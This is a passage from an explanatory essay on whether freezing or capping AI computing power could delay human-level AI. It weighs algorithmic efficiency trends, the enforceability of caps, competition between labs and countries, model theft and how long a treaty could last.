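The figure for efficiency is less certain. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or close to a threefold gain each year. But their data ended in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before, and that the change came in April 2024. Some of the speedup probably came from using more computing power for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that efficiency is improving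 twice as fast. If efficiency were, the yearly gain would be ninefold, and a freeze would cause a delay of only 1.2 years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait with computing power frozen | Wait if it grows fourfold a year | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | About 10 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 2.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 9-fold | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |

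The table is based on the assumption that a freeze wouldn't slow research, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the freeze cut the yearly gain from threefold to twofold, the wait would rise from 2.8 years to about ten, and human-level AI would arrive around the end of 2036. A freeze would therefore slow research a lot if Erdil is right that experiments are the bottleneck, but would delay human-level AI only a little if Kokotajlo is right that automated researchers can make rapid progress without many more chips.

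A cap on the size of a single training run would still let companies use the rest of their chips for experiments, which is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also bans some research.

Governments could lower the cap to keep up with better algorithms, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds annually, to 1/243 of its original level after five years. A training run of 10^24 operations would take 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, about a month. Five years later, four of those chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Inspectors can find a building with 1,000 AI chips, but finding every group of four would be almost impossible.

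### Whether prevention can last

The first argument that human-level AI can't be deliberately delayed is about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Each company would prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others stop, and countries have the same incentive.

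Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer on China and agrees with it: America has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This justifies a short delay better than a long one, because a country with a six-month lead would probably lose it by stopping alone for a year.

Prevention is even harder because trained models are easy to copy. A model is a file that a thief can carry off on a few drives, and Chinese companies already publish models only months behind the best American ones. Governments could not recall every copy, even with a treaty. A government could also sign a ban and secretly break it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

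AI is easier to police than germs in one respect, because building it currently takes a huge industrial effort. Factories in Taiwan make most leading-edge AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. If the United States, China and a few of their allies agreed on a limit, they could probably stop anyone else from openly training a much larger model. Companies could help by reporting how they use their chips. Anthropic has begun to do this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents.

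Rivals may also keep to an agreement because they share a fear. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons, however, because it can earn its developers billions of dollars and has become three times easier to build every year.

Preventing human-level AI is more plausible for a decade than for centuries. If a ban had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 76% chance of lasting nine years and a 0.2% chance of lasting 200. A ban that began in 2029, before anyone had built human-level AI, would need to last only seven years to make every forecast of arrival by 2035 wrong.
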